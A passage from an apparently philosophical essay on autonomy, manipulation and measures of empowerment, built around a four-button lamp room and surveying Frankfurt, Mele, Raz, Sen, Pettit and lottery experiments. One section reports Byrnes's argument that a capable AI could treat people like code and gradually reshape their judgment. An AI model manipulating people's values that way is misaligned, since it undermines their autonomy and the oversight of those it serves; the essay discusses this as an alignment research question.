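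The manipulated chooser therefore fails Watson's test if the hypnotist has planted an urge that conflicts with her values, but passes if he has also changed her values to match. The coin-flipper passes if she thinks leaving the matter to chance is worthwhile, perhaps because she enjoys surprises. If she thinks lighting the red lamp would be best but obeys the coin anyway, she acts against her judgment. Watson's theory requires a chooser to have a view about what is worth doing, but that view can be wrong, and she need not know which button does what.

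Watson himself came to doubt that a person's values determine whether a choice is their own, because people sometimes wholeheartedly do things they don't think best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who concludes that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption, but can't recognise herself in that action. If she keeps the child, she acts against her own judgment, but it would be odd to say that the choice isn't hers.

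Other philosophers, including Susan Wolf, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, require a person's motives to respond to the reasons there actually are. Wolf's best-known example is JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator. He grows up admiring his father and as an adult has people tortured on a whim. JoJo acts on his own values and is glad to have them, but his upbringing has left him unable to see what is wrong with torture. Wolf concludes that he is not responsible for what he does.

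Theories of this kind demand the most understanding, because they require a person to be able to recognise what she has reason to do. One argument for them in the encyclopedia fits the misinformed chooser well. If someone authorises an action only because she mistakes what it amounts to, there is a sense in which she has not authorised what she is really doing. The misinformed chooser authorises lighting the red lamp but actually lights the blue one.

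The encyclopedia's main objection to these theories uses the example of Shakespeare's Othello, who kills his wife because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. He has badly misunderstood what he has reason to do, and he may be too jealous to see the evidence, but the decision to kill her is still his own. On this view, the misinformed chooser's decision to press the button is also her own, and her mistake affects only whether she gets what she wanted.

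The ability to respond to reasons doesn't rule out manipulation either. Suppose the manipulated chooser would give up the red lamp if she learned that it would wake a sleeping child. Her planted wish is then as responsive to reasons as most people's wishes are. The coin-flipper might also put her coin away for the child's sake, although within her routine she ignores a good reason to press the red lamp's button, her wish to have it lit.

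### How the desire arose

Alfred Mele's example of Ann and Beth suggests that all these theories leave something out. *The Parallel Manipulation Argument* gives a recent version. Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher. Beth is just as talented, but she enjoys other things more and does only as much academic work as she must. Their dean wants more from Beth, so he has a team of psychologists and brainwashers give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy. When she reflects on her new life, she approves of it for the same reasons Ann approves of hers.

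The two women's minds are now identical in the relevant respects, so no theory based only on their present state can treat them differently. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, concludes that autonomy must depend partly on the past. He considers the reply that Beth must have lost some ability, such as the ability to question her values, but the brainwashers could leave that ability intact and make the new values so central that she judges everything else by them. Talbert, in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, points out that on the historical view, two people could produce the same behaviour in exactly the same way and only one of them be responsible for it, purely because their histories differ.

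In John Christman's original 1991 theory, whether a desire was autonomous depended on whether the person approved of how it developed, or would have approved if she had considered it. In his later version, it depends on whether she would feel alienated from the desire after sustained reflection on how it arose. Understanding matters here in a way it does not for Frankfurt, because the test is what she would think if she knew where her desire came from, though she need not actually know. If the manipulated chooser would be horrified to hear about the hypnotist, her wish for the red lamp is not autonomous, even if she acts on it happily.

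But Beth, with her new values, may be grateful to the dean instead of horrified. Weimer objects that a person's reaction to her history depends on the mind she has now, which the brainwashers have changed.

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele relies instead on the person's actual history. Roughly, a value is not authentically her own if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life, and she can't now get rid of it. This capacity includes the ability to assess and revise her values. Rewriting Beth's values while she slept bypassed it, whereas persuading her with arguments would have engaged it. The theory doesn't require her to know about buttons or even her own history. Its verdict on the manipulated chooser is less obvious. The hypnotist bypassed her judgment, but if she could easily drop her wish for the red lamp, this condition alone does not show that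 the wish isn't hers.

A good history isn't enough to make a choice a person's own. Mele describes Alice, an addiction specialist who makes herself a heroin addict to study the experience. When she later decides the experiment is too dangerous, she can't get rid of the craving. She developed the desire autonomously, but she no longer controls whether she keeps it. Similarly, the coin-flipper might adopt her routine after careful thought and later find that she can't give it up.

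A further question is whether a person needs any history at all. In his 2025 paper on moral responsibility, Mele imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with beliefs and values already in place and the ability to shed any of them. He thinks that if such a being is possible, she could be responsible for her very first action. He therefore requires only that a person *lack* a certain kind of past, one in which manipulators suddenly and radically transformed the values she was responsible for having, without her consent. A very kind person who wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer has such a past.

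Implants differ in their effects. Mele's example is Phil, who often spends his Saturdays building houses for charity and believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. One night, surgeons implant the belief that he does deserve credit for what he does. The next morning he builds a house as usual. Mele expects few readers to deny that Phil is responsible for this good deed, despite the implanted belief. Phil would have built houses without the implant, whereas the kind person would never have killed anyone. This suggests that the manipulated chooser's case depends partly on what she would have wanted if the hypnotist had left her alone.

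### Having enough to choose from

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), was more interested in whole lives than in single choices. He described an autonomous person as part author of her own life, and said that autonomy requires certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

Two of Raz's examples explain the condition about options. In the first, a man falls into a pit and stays there for the rest of his life, with enough food to live on and hardly any room to move. He can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. In the second, a woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. She needs all her strength and ingenuity to stay alive and never has a chance to think about anything else. Raz denies that either has an autonomous life, because the man has only trivial choices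 and the woman, whose choices matter enormously, can sensibly aim only at survival.

Capacity empowerment cannot show what is wrong with these lives, because it counts distinguishable outcomes whether or not they matter. If the man makes three independent yes-or-no choices and can tell all eight combinations apart, his capacity is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, more than anyone has in the four-button room. The woman's may be higher, because she can run to many parts of the island. By Raz's standard, a life spent lighting lamps would be much like the man's life in the pit.

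Raz also distinguished manipulation from coercion, which takes options away. Manipulation leaves the options in place but distorts how a person forms preferences and makes decisions. The manipulated chooser therefore fails the independence condition even though all four buttons still work. The coin-flipper is independent, has the same options as anyone else in the room, and chooses to use the coin. But Raz contrasted autonomy with drifting through life without exercising one's capacity to choose, so someone who tossed a coin for her career, her home and her marriage would not count as the author of her life in his sense.

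The mental abilities that Raz required include planning and grasping what means would achieve one's goals. The uninformed chooser could meet this requirement, because it demands a general ability to understand, not knowledge of any particular fact. Medical ethics, by contrast, normally requires a patient to understand the particular treatment she agrees to.

Some of Raz's critics think he was too selective about which options count. He held that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of good things, and that having bad options adds nothing. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* rejects both claims as too strong. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that at least some people need access to partly immoral options for their choices to be adequate.

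### Other people's power

Relational theories of autonomy, which many feminist philosophers defend, hold that a person's relationships and social position affect whether she governs herself. *Relational Autonomy* (2000), edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, made the term widely known. The theories vary in how much they require for autonomy.

Marina Oshana's theory of autonomy is among the most demanding. In *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006), she describes a woman who gives up her career as a doctor to live under the Taliban in complete dependence on men. The woman does this out of religious conviction, after careful thought and without coercion. Frankfurt and Watson would have to call her choice autonomous, and so might Christman and Mele. Oshana says the woman's life is not autonomous, because other people now have the authority to decide almost everything about it. On this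 theory, the manipulated chooser's independence depends both on what the hypnotist did to her last night and on how much power he still has over her.

Stoljar's own argument concerned the content of people's motives. In a 2000 paper, she discussed women in California who had risked unwanted pregnancy by not using contraception, partly because they had absorbed the idea that a respectable woman doesn't plan to have sex. The women had reasons for their decisions, and the decisions could pass the usual tests of reflection and endorsement. Stoljar argued that the decisions were not autonomous because they rested on false and oppressive ideas about women. Her theory does require understanding, in the sense that a person must be able to see that such ideas are false.

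Paul Benson made a weaker demand, that a person trust her own ability to make decisions and answer for them. His example comes from the film *Gaslight* (1944), in which a husband makes his wife doubt her sanity. She may still have desires and endorse them, but she no longer regards herself as fit to decide anything. The manipulated chooser could meet Benson's condition, because a planted wish need not shake her confidence. So could the coin-flipper, unless she tosses the coin because she thinks her own judgment is worthless.

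Critics often worry that the demanding theories deny autonomy to people who sincerely accept a subordinate role. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, distinguishes approaches that allow a person any values she accepts on her own from approaches that test her values against an objective standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requiring independence from other people's authority risks reserving the word "autonomous" for ways of life that a particular theorist approves of. A nun or a soldier, for instance, may freely promise obedience. The demanding theories also pose a practical danger. Autonomy normally protects adults from interference, so officials who decide that a woman's choice isn't really hers may feel entitled to overrule it.

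Oshana's view is easier to accept if we separate the decision from the life that follows. When the coin-flipper hires a guard to force her hand, she makes the arrangement herself but loses control of the later presses. The doctor's decision can likewise be her own even if she governs very little afterwards. Her lack of control doesn't by itself give anyone the right to reverse her decision. Stoljar's view is harder to defend this way because it denies that the decision itself was autonomous, and most people's decisions rest on some false ideas they picked up from others. Researchers who study preferences adapted to poor conditions face the same difficulty.

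### Uncaused choices

None of these theories requires a person's choices to be free of prior causes. Incompatibilists, who hold that nobody can choose freely in a fully determined world, consider this a mistake. Derk Pereboom starts with a man whose thoughts neuroscientists control and moves by small steps to a man with an ordinary upbringing in a determined universe. He argues that no step introduces a difference that could make the man responsible. By this reasoning, if Beth fails to govern herself because the dean's team caused her values, Ann also fails to govern herself, because her genes and upbringing caused hers.

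The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes applies a similar thought to the ordinary ideas of empowerment and manipulation in his May 2026 essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He wants to build AI systems that inform people without manipulating them, but argues that the distinction between informing and manipulating rests on a false picture of the mind.

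Byrnes argues that when something keeps surprising us, we tend to treat the unpredictability as part of its nature. If its surprising movements keep leading to the same result, we say that it *wants* that result. For example, someone might reach for a mug in different ways but always end up drinking the coffee. We picture this wanting, including our own, as a source of action that has no cause itself. Byrnes thinks this is why a causal explanation can feel like a loss of control. A person who learns that a hormone from her empty stomach is making her want food may feel a little like a puppet. He adds that this picture is somewhat specific to mainstream Western culture.

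On this picture, a person's will is uncaused, and she is empowered when she can accomplish whatever she wants. She is manipulated when the causes of her action lead back to somebody else's will. If Bob lies to her about what a button does and she presses it, people trace the press to Bob. But every desire has causes in biology and circumstance, and someone who understood them completely could trace an action's causes back past any person. Byrnes concludes that the better one can model a person, "the less coherent is the idea that they are expressing their agency", or that anyone is empowering or manipulating them. A very capable AI might come to see people as a programmer sees code, as systems that respond predictably to whatever one does to them.

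Effective empowerment can shrink as an analyst records more about a person's wishes and circumstances, much as Byrnes describes. In a fully determined world, a complete record would reduce everyone's effective empowerment to zero. Capacity empowerment would not fall, because it assumes free choice only for the purpose of calculation, without implying that anyone's choices are uncaused.

The theories of autonomy also still hold when prediction improves. Suppose an observer has a perfect model of Ann and Beth, including their pasts. He can predict everything they will do, and he can also see whether each endorses her desires, whether she would change her mind for a good reason, and whether someone instilled her values by bypassing her judgment. This knowledge makes Frankfurt's, Wolf's and Mele's tests easier to apply, because they depend on which causes produced a choice, not on whether it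 had any. Adding an uncaused element would not obviously help, since it would invite the luck objection.

One commenter on the essay described deception without mentioning free will: a speaker says false or partly true things that predictably give a listener mistaken beliefs, and the listener then acts in ways that serve the speaker's preferences. This covers Bob's lie, and the misinformed chooser if somebody swapped her labels for his own ends. Byrnes answered that any single example may avoid the idea of free will, but that the idea still influences how people think about such cases in general. He also accepted that there can be well-defined notions that overlap with the ordinary ones.

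It is an open question how far the ordinary notions depend on uncaused choice. According to Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, incompatibilists and compatibilists mostly agree that a victim of brainwashing seems unfree. Incompatibilists attribute this impression to her lack of ultimate control, while many compatibilists attribute it to the damage that manipulation does to her mental capacities. If these compatibilists are right, people's judgments about manipulation already rest on something that a scientist could detect.

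### Counsel and manipulation

Byrnes's second argument does not depend on free will. Even if we allow that desires have causes, he thinks, nobody has found a principled line between changing a person's goals in a good way, by counselling her, and in a bad way, by manipulating her. People tend to say "counsel" when they like an influence and "manipulation" when they don't. Byrnes points out that a less friendly title would also have described Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*.

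Another AI safety researcher, Max Harms, suggested as a stopgap that an AI should avoid changing people's values from what they would have been if it had done nothing. Harms acknowledged that this would discourage even a harmless conversation about the history of philosophy. Byrnes adds that plain facts can change what people want. If someone tells the informed chooser that the red lamp is about to overheat, she will want a different one.

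An adviser could instead aim at what the person would conclude if she had unlimited time to reflect. Moving her towards that conclusion would then count as counsel, and moving her away from it would count as manipulation. This test would give a clear verdict if such reflection had a definite result, but Byrnes asks whether it does, since a person with unlimited time might go mad. He also doesn't know how to train an AI to have such an abstract aim.

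Byrnes thinks that, in the ordinary sense, an honest adviser is roughly one who doesn't care what the person ends up wanting. This distinguishes a neutral reference book from an advertisement. But a good teacher cares very much whether her students understand, and plans her lessons accordingly. Since beliefs affect desires, she is also partly planning what they will want. One commenter proposed that AI advisers should mostly influence people's beliefs on the questions they ask about, without considering what those beliefs will lead them to do. An adviser could sometimes act with the consequences in mind, as long as it did so openly, for example by leaving a note explaining a worry.

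Several commenters would let people decide which influences to accept. One commenter argued that a therapist's influence is guidance rather than manipulation because the patient has consented to having her attitudes changed. Another replied that some people who consent to therapy or coaching later feel manipulated by the therapist or coach. A third thought that human judgment would give decent results in practice even without an exact definition. Byrnes worries that human judgment would not restrain a capable AI that could gradually change that judgment.

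Mele's idea of bypassing works well for hypnosis and for surgery during sleep, where we can apply it without deciding whether anyone's will is uncaused. It works less well when someone changes a person's mind by talking to her. Suppose that a friend wants the blue lamp lit for reasons of his own. He knows that the informed chooser loves the sea, so he remarks that the blue lamp makes the room look like a beach at dusk. She thinks about it, agrees, and presses the third button. His remark is true, and she has used her own judgment. Another friend, who only wanted her to enjoy the evening, might have said the same thing.

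## Does freedom require making the choice oneself?

People often get what they want without doing anything to bring it about. In the 1940s, Sri Lanka greatly expanded its medical services, partly to fight malaria, and began distributing free or subsidised food. The death rate fell from 20.6 per thousand people in 1940 to 12.6 in 1950. In *Freedom of Choice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1987) regards such public measures as increasing people's freedom to live long. A villager who escaped malaria because of these measures had usually played no part in carrying them out.

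The formal measure does not count this as empowering her. If A is anything the villager does and S′ is whether her region has malaria, the mutual information between them is 0, because the campaign goes ahead whatever she does. She may gain indirectly, since a healthy person can do more than one in bed with a fever, and her capacity empowerment over later outcomes would then rise. But she has no influence over whether malaria disappears, even if she wants that more than anything else.

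### Control and effective power

Sen distinguishes freedom as control, which means making the choice oneself, from freedom as effective power, which means that things go as one would choose, whoever makes the choice. The villager would choose to live without malaria, so on Sen's view the campaign gives her more effective power, although she controls no more than before.

The distinction is connected with Sen's 1970 theorem, the "liberal paradox". It shows that no rule for combining people's preferences into a social decision can work for all possible preferences, adopt whatever everybody prefers, and still give at least two people the final say over something in their private lives. In *Capability and Freedom*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) explains that having the final say can mean two things. A person may make the choice herself, which he calls decisive choice. Or the outcome may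 depend on what she would have chosen, whether or not she makes the choice herself, which he calls decisive preference.

Sen defends the second meaning with the example of an unconscious patient. Her doctors think a treatment would improve her chances, but they know she would refuse it, so they don't give it to her. She makes no choice, yet Sen thinks the doctors serve her liberty. He says the same of police who prevent street crime, since a resident who doesn't want to be mugged gets what she wants even though the police exercise control.

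Suppose a woman in the four-button room can't reach the buttons, but an attendant who has known her for years can tell which lamp she wants and lights it for her. Nothing she does affects the lamps, so her capacity empowerment is 0 bits. But if she wants each lamp equally often, the mutual information between her wishes and the lamps is 2 bits. Sen would say she has effective power over the lamps.

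### Benefits without effort

Sen proposed judging how well off people are by their capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to do and be things they value, such as being well nourished or moving about freely. The philosopher G. A. Cohen agreed that this was better than looking only at people's possessions or happiness, but he thought the word "capability" left out the things goods do for people that people do not do for themselves. Food makes a baby healthy although the baby exercises no capability, and an adult can get nourishment from a drip. Cohen used the word "midfare" for everything that goods do for people, with or without their participation.

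*Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* (Begon 2015) presents Cohen's criticism as a dilemma. If a capability requires control, Sen's account of well-being is too "athletic", because it leaves out the benefits people receive passively. If it doesn't, Sen is using "freedom" for almost anything good that happens to a person, including events that match her wishes by coincidence.

Sen replied that he never intended the athletic reading. Pettit supports him but adds that a person's preference is decisive only if she gets what she prefers *because* she prefers it, which rules out coincidences. If the attendant lights the lamps in an order of his own that happens to match the woman's wishes all week, she is satisfied but has no power over the lamps. Pettit argues that the police are different because they act on a preference that citizens share, and citizens would force them to change if they stopped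 doing so.

Serena Olsaretti offered another reply, arguing that being healthy or well nourished improves a person's life only if she endorses it, and that people are more likely to endorse things they are free to refuse. Begon objects that Olsaretti sets such a low standard for endorsement that even a brainwashed person might count as endorsing her life. If brainwashing became reliable enough, Olsaretti's argument would no longer give a government any reason to leave people free.

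Begon instead accepts that freedom requires control, but denies that this implies an athletic view of well-being. A life without malaria is good for the villager even if she had no say in it. But capabilities are a goal for governments, and on the liberal view Begon defends, governments should give people control over their lives rather than maximize well-being by any means. Begon does not try to persuade readers who care little about autonomy.

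Separating the two questions works well for Cohen's baby and the patient on a drip. Both benefit greatly, and calling the benefit freedom adds nothing. The villager's case is less clear because she has a preference about malaria, and the campaign may or may not be a response to it.

### Depending on goodwill

Pettit thinks that getting what one prefers amounts to freedom only if two further conditions hold. The first is that the person would get her way whatever she preferred. Suppose a prisoner wants to leave prison but can't. If getting what she wants were enough, she could become free by learning to want prison. Similarly, an attendant who always lights the red lamp gives no power to a woman who happens to want red.

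The second test is that her success must not depend on somebody's favour. Pettit imagines an oil-rich ruler who, perhaps on a whim, pays for excellent food, schools and hospitals for his subjects and subsidises helicopter travel. They are free to use these things or not. But he can withdraw them whenever he likes, so Pettit denies that his subjects have the capabilities Sen cares about. It would be worse if they had to flatter the ruler and his favourites to keep the benefits coming.

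In later work, Pettit illustrates the point with Nora, the wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband lets her do almost anything she likes, apart from eating macaroons. Pettit still considers her unfree, because her husband could stop her at any time. He calls the kind of freedom she lacks non-domination.

Sen did not accept this as an account of capability. Qizilbash, in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, describes the three cases he used in reply. In the first, a disabled woman has nobody to help her and can't leave her house. In the second, volunteers always take her wherever she wants to go. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. On Pettit's view she is free to go out only in the third case. Sen thinks she is also free in the second, and that a theory which treats the first two cases alike misses the most important difference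 between them.

Qizilbash suggests that Sen's approach could also distinguish relying on volunteers from having servants, if depending on goodwill damages the woman's self-respect. People value self-respect, so she would lack a capability with volunteers that she has with servants. This seems a reasonable way to keep both distinctions, though it makes the harm of dependence vary with how she feels about being helped. A woman who doesn't mind asking volunteers for a lift could still be stuck at home if they stopped coming.

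If she has to ask for help, capacity empowerment gives the same result as Sen's view. The volunteers and the servants both take her wherever she asks, so she can reach the same number of places with either. The measure depends on how other people actually behave, so the volunteers' ability to refuse affects it only if they sometimes do refuse. The measure could even rise as the ruler's subjects learned to flatter him, since flattery would be another action that affected what they received.

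### Control shared with other people

The malaria campaign seems to fail Pettit's first test. A villager who wanted malaria to stay would not get her way, so her preference is not decisive.

Pettit argues that a citizen shares control with others. A democratic government avoids policies that would provoke its citizens, so they influence it even when they do nothing. He calls this virtual control because citizens would step in if things stopped going as they wished, much like Frankfurt's driver, who lets the car coast but is ready to intervene. Pettit's later essay *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* treats the difference between active and virtual control as separate from who makes the choice.

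Sen's work on famine gives some evidence that such control exists. In an address published in The New York Review of Books, he recalls the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed about three million people although the food supply was not exceptionally low. India has had no substantial famine since independence in 1947, despite serious droughts and floods. The method for preventing famines, offering paid public work to people who had lost their incomes, dated largely from British rules of 1880. Sen argues that governments began to use it promptly because they now faced elections, opposition parties and a fairly free press. Many other things also changed at independence, but he adds that it is hard to find any famine in a democracy with a free press.

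Begon would let the people affected decide whether to eradicate malaria. A woman may choose sterilisation, even though it ends her control over whether to have children later, but a government may not impose it on her. Similarly, a community may decide to get rid of malaria, but a government should not do so without consulting it. Olsaretti had thought it implausible to care about people's control over malaria instead of its eradication. Begon accepts this focus on control, and points out that no individual could have sole control over a shared environment without taking it away from her neighbours.

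A vote would give the villager only very slight control, because one vote rarely decides an election. She gets what she wants almost entirely because her neighbours want it too. That is still better than depending on a ruler's whim, since the campaign continues only while enough people like her support it, but voting doesn't help the rare villager who disagrees.

### Counting options

On Pettit's first test, a person's freedom depends partly on options she doesn't take. In ordinary economic theory, these options have no value of their own. Sen points out that if a shopper could no longer buy anything except what she was going to buy anyway, she would be as well off as before under the standard theory of the consumer. He thinks this confuses how free she is with how much her freedom contributes to her well-being, since she is less free even if she buys the same things.

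The single-minded chooser, who always lights the red lamp, is such a shopper. If somebody removes the other three lamps, her capacity empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0, while her effective empowerment stays at 0. Only capacity empowerment reflects the loss Sen has in mind.

Economists have tried to say exactly how much freedom a set of options offers. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, began with three axioms that seem hard to reject. Here, A ≿ B means that set A offers at least as much freedom of choice as set B, A ≻ B means that it offers more, and A ∼ B means that both offer the same amount.

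- A person with only one option has no choice, so all such sets are equal: {x} ∼ {y}.
- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone: {x, y} ≻ {x}.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare. For any z that is in neither set, A ≿ B if and only if A ∪ {z} ≿ B ∪ {z}.

If the ranking is also consistent, so that A ≿ B and B ≿ C together imply A ≿ C, only one ranking satisfies all three:

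A ≿ B if and only if |A| ≥ |B|

Here |A| is the number of options in A, so the amount of freedom depends only on how many options there are. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this a "naive principle".

We can see why by imagining rooms with lamps that a person can light. By the first axiom, a room with only a red lamp offers as much freedom as one with only a green lamp. If we add a blue lamp to both rooms, they remain equal by the third axiom, so {red, blue} ∼ {green, blue}. The same steps let us replace blue with yellow, so {green, blue} ∼ {green, yellow}. By replacing one lamp at a time, we can turn any room into any other with the same number of lamps without changing the amount of freedom.

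The second axiom then ranks rooms with different numbers of lamps. {red, blue} offers more than {red}, and adding a green lamp to both gives {red, blue, green} ≻ {red, green}. Since all rooms with two lamps are equal, three lamps offer more than any two. The same argument applies to rooms with more lamps.

When every action has one certain result, capacity empowerment also depends only on the number of distinguishable outcomes, n. It equals log₂ n, which rises whenever n does, so it satisfies the three axioms and ranks rooms exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's rule does. However, the second lamp adds 1 bit, the third about 0.58 and the fourth about 0.42, whereas a count rises by one each time.

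Critics often reject the third axiom because it ignores how similar the options are. Suppose one commuter can travel only by train and another only in a blue car. By the first axiom, they have equal freedom. If each is also offered a red car, the first can choose between a train and a car, while the second can choose only the colour of her car. Yet the third axiom requires their freedom to remain equal. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed a rule that puts similar options into groups and counts the groups. Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, showed that only this rule satisfies a revised set of axioms, just as only counting the options individually satisfies the original set.

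Someone still has to say which options are similar. The formal measure groups outcomes that a person's senses can't tell apart. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, groups options whose differences don't matter to the person or by convention. If she can send her opinion to a newspaper by letter or by email and doesn't care which, he counts one option, while the formal measure would count two if her sensor recorded the envelope.

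### Good options and bad ones

Sen's main objection to counting options is that it ignores how good they are. Suppose one person regards her three options as bad, awful and gruesome, while another regards hers as good, excellent and superb. Counting rates them as equally free, which Sen finds absurd. Capacity empowerment also gives them equal scores, since a person who can choose among three kinds of electric shock has log₂ 3 bits, the same as one who can choose among three lamps.

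Ian Carter argues that freedom has value whatever a person would choose, which he calls its non-specific value. One argument for this is that people do not know what they will want in ten years, or which of their present opinions are mistaken, so they have a reason to want freedom in general and not just the freedom to do particular things. Carter also worries about paternalism, because a government that promotes only the options it considers valuable has already made part of the choice for its citizens.

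On this view, the person with three awful options is badly off because her options are awful, not because she has less freedom. Sen replied to Carter in 1996 that the value of being free to choose between two things depends on how one values those things. Their positions are closer than they look, because Sen had himself separated the extent of a person's freedom from its importance to her well-being, and Carter could use that distinction to explain why two equally free people are not equally fortunate. They still disagree about whether anyone can measure the extent of freedom without judging the options.

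Carter's argument from foresight is convincing for lamps of different colours, since tastes change. It is much weaker for three methods of execution, because a prisoner has little reason to keep all three available in case she changes her mind. A harder case is an option that is bad for a person but still one she might want, such as an unhealthy diet. *Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom* uses Olsaretti's claim about endorsement to defend such options. If people are unlikely to endorse a good life forced on them, there is a reason to leave them free to live badly.

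In *Ranking Opportunity Sets*, Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1994) developed rankings that use both a person's preferences and her freedom of choice. The two can conflict, for instance when one set has the best option and the other has more options. Any complete ranking then needs a rule for how many extra options make up for losing the best one.

### Options a person could have preferred

In "Autonomy-Freedom and Deliberation" (2003), Sebastiano Bavetta and Francesco Guala proposed another way to decide which options count. On their measure, an option counts towards a person's "autonomy freedom" only if she could have come to prefer it by deliberating. They wanted it to suit people who value making up their own minds. John Stuart Mill had expressed a similar idea in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that people exercise their judgment only when they make choices.

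To apply the idea, an analyst lists the ways the person might have ranked the options after thinking the matter over. An option counts if it comes first in at least one of these rankings. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested something similar in 1982, but they used the preferences that any reasonable person might have, while Bavetta and Guala use those that this particular person might have had.

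The coin-flipper could have come to prefer any of the four lamps, so all four count for her, as they do for the informed chooser. She has plenty to deliberate about, but she lets the coin decide. She still gets the full score, because it depends on having the opportunity to make up one's mind, not on using it.

The single-minded chooser's autonomy freedom depends on why she always wants the red lamp. If she once considered all four lamps and might have settled on blue, all four count. If she has a compulsion and no amount of thought could have led her to another lamp, only the red one counts, and she has no more autonomy freedom than a person with a single button. Effective empowerment is 0 bits and capacity empowerment is 2 bits in both cases. Of the three measures, only autonomy freedom distinguishes a settled taste from a compulsion, which makes it more useful for judging whether a choice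 is a person's own.

The drawback of this improvement is that nobody can observe the preferences a person might have had. It also does not fully answer Sen. If a person could never rank "gruesome" above "bad", the gruesome option is excluded, as it should be. But the good option is also excluded if she could never rank it above "superb". Each set then has one option that counts, so the sets still tie.

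### Opportunity without settled preferences

Sen, Pettit, and Bavetta and Guala all use what a person prefers, or would prefer, to judge how free she is. Sugden doubts that people always have preferences definite enough for this. In an example he developed with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, a man called Joe chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is at the front of the counter. Joe need not have made a mistake, because he may know everything about his health, reason perfectly well, and still find cake more tempting when it is closer.

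In "The Opportunity Criterion" (2004) and *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden concludes that people have an interest in opportunity itself, meaning the ability to get whatever they may turn out to want at the time. He describes a responsible person as treating all her choices as her own, even when they are inconsistent. She doesn't need a planner to work out what she really wants. Sugden can also compare opportunities without counting options, at least in simple cases, because a set that contains every option in another set and more gives her at least as much opportunity.

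In this theory, the coin-flipper has opportunity because she can light whichever lamp she wants, and she is free to let a coin decide. The single-minded chooser has just as much opportunity, and taking away the three lamps she never uses would reduce it, since she might want the blue one tomorrow. Sugden therefore agrees with capacity empowerment about both women, and he doesn't ask whether either has thought about her choice.

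His theory also implies a limit on what an attendant could do for them. An attendant can give the informed chooser effective power by lighting the lamp she would have chosen. He can't do this for Joe, because what Joe would choose depends on where the cake is, and the attendant would have to decide that first. Letting Joe choose for himself doesn't remove the problem entirely, since somebody in the cafeteria still has to put either the cake or the fruit at the front. But Joe can then reach past the cake and take the fruit, which he couldn't do if the attendant brought him a plate.

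## Do people feel empowered when they are?

A woman in the four-button room can feel in control of the lamps even when the buttons are disconnected, or feel helpless when the buttons work. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have studied such mismatches by setting how much control people actually have, usually in a lottery or a computer game. They then ask people how much control they have, or measure how much they will pay to keep it.

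Researchers who study people's use of technology don't always separate feeling empowered from being empowered. Bennett and colleagues reviewed 161 papers. In the largest group, 33 papers on ageing and accessibility, agency mostly meant what people's health and circumstances let them do. In the next largest, 32 papers on games, social media and entertainment, it usually meant how free and in control people felt.

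### Choosing a lottery ticket

The best-known experiment on feeling in control without having control comes from *The Illusion of Control*, by the psychologist Ellen Langer (1975). She used the title phrase for expecting to succeed more often than the odds justify. As Clark and Wohl (2021) describe it, she offered office workers $1 lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven people chose their own card. The experimenter gave another 26 people cards that matched those chosen by the first group. When Langer later asked what they would sell their tickets for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96.

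A ticket-holder's choice determines which card she holds, but it has 0 bits of mutual information with whether she wins. Langer concluded that people feel more confident when a game of chance includes features of a game of skill, such as choice, competition or familiar materials.

A high selling price isn't good evidence of that confidence. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that people may have chosen a player they liked, or expected to regret selling a ticket they had picked if it went on to win. Either would raise the price without making anyone feel more likely to win. Kühberger and colleagues reported in 1995 that they had tried to replicate Langer's finding and a related one in four experiments, and failed each time. Their article is quoted in a blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015).

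Klusowski and colleagues then ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first, participants either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won if the winning number was among them. On a nine-point scale, choosers rated their likelihood of winning at 5.49 and the others rated theirs at 5.45. In another experiment, participants could bet any part of a 50-cent bonus on a single number. Choosers and non-choosers both bet 21 cents on average. Participants did feel more likely to succeed when choosing improved their chances.

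In the few cases where choosers seemed more confident, Klusowski and colleagues found a different explanation. For example, some people may believe the middle of three tickets is lucky, although the experimenter has told them all three have the same chance. If they can choose, they take the middle ticket and say it is more likely to win. If they receive a ticket at random, most get a different one and don't say this about it. Choosers will then be more confident on average, but only because choosing lets them act on a belief they already had.

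In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (2024), Monson, James and colleagues repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people. A computer put a $1 prize in one of three boxes at random, and participants estimated each box's chances. About 22% gave unequal chances after choosing a box, about 22% after receiving one at random, and about 21% before they had a box. People who believed in fate, star signs or lucky numbers were more likely to give unequal chances, and so were those with more severe gambling problems.

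By contrast, *The deployment of personal luck* (2002) reports that having a choice in a game of chance made people feel luckier and more likely to win. But the later experiments are much larger, and they tested the explanation based on earlier beliefs. Merely making a choice therefore does not usually seem to give people a false sense of control over the result, although about a fifth misjudge the odds for other reasons.

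### Claiming somebody else's movement

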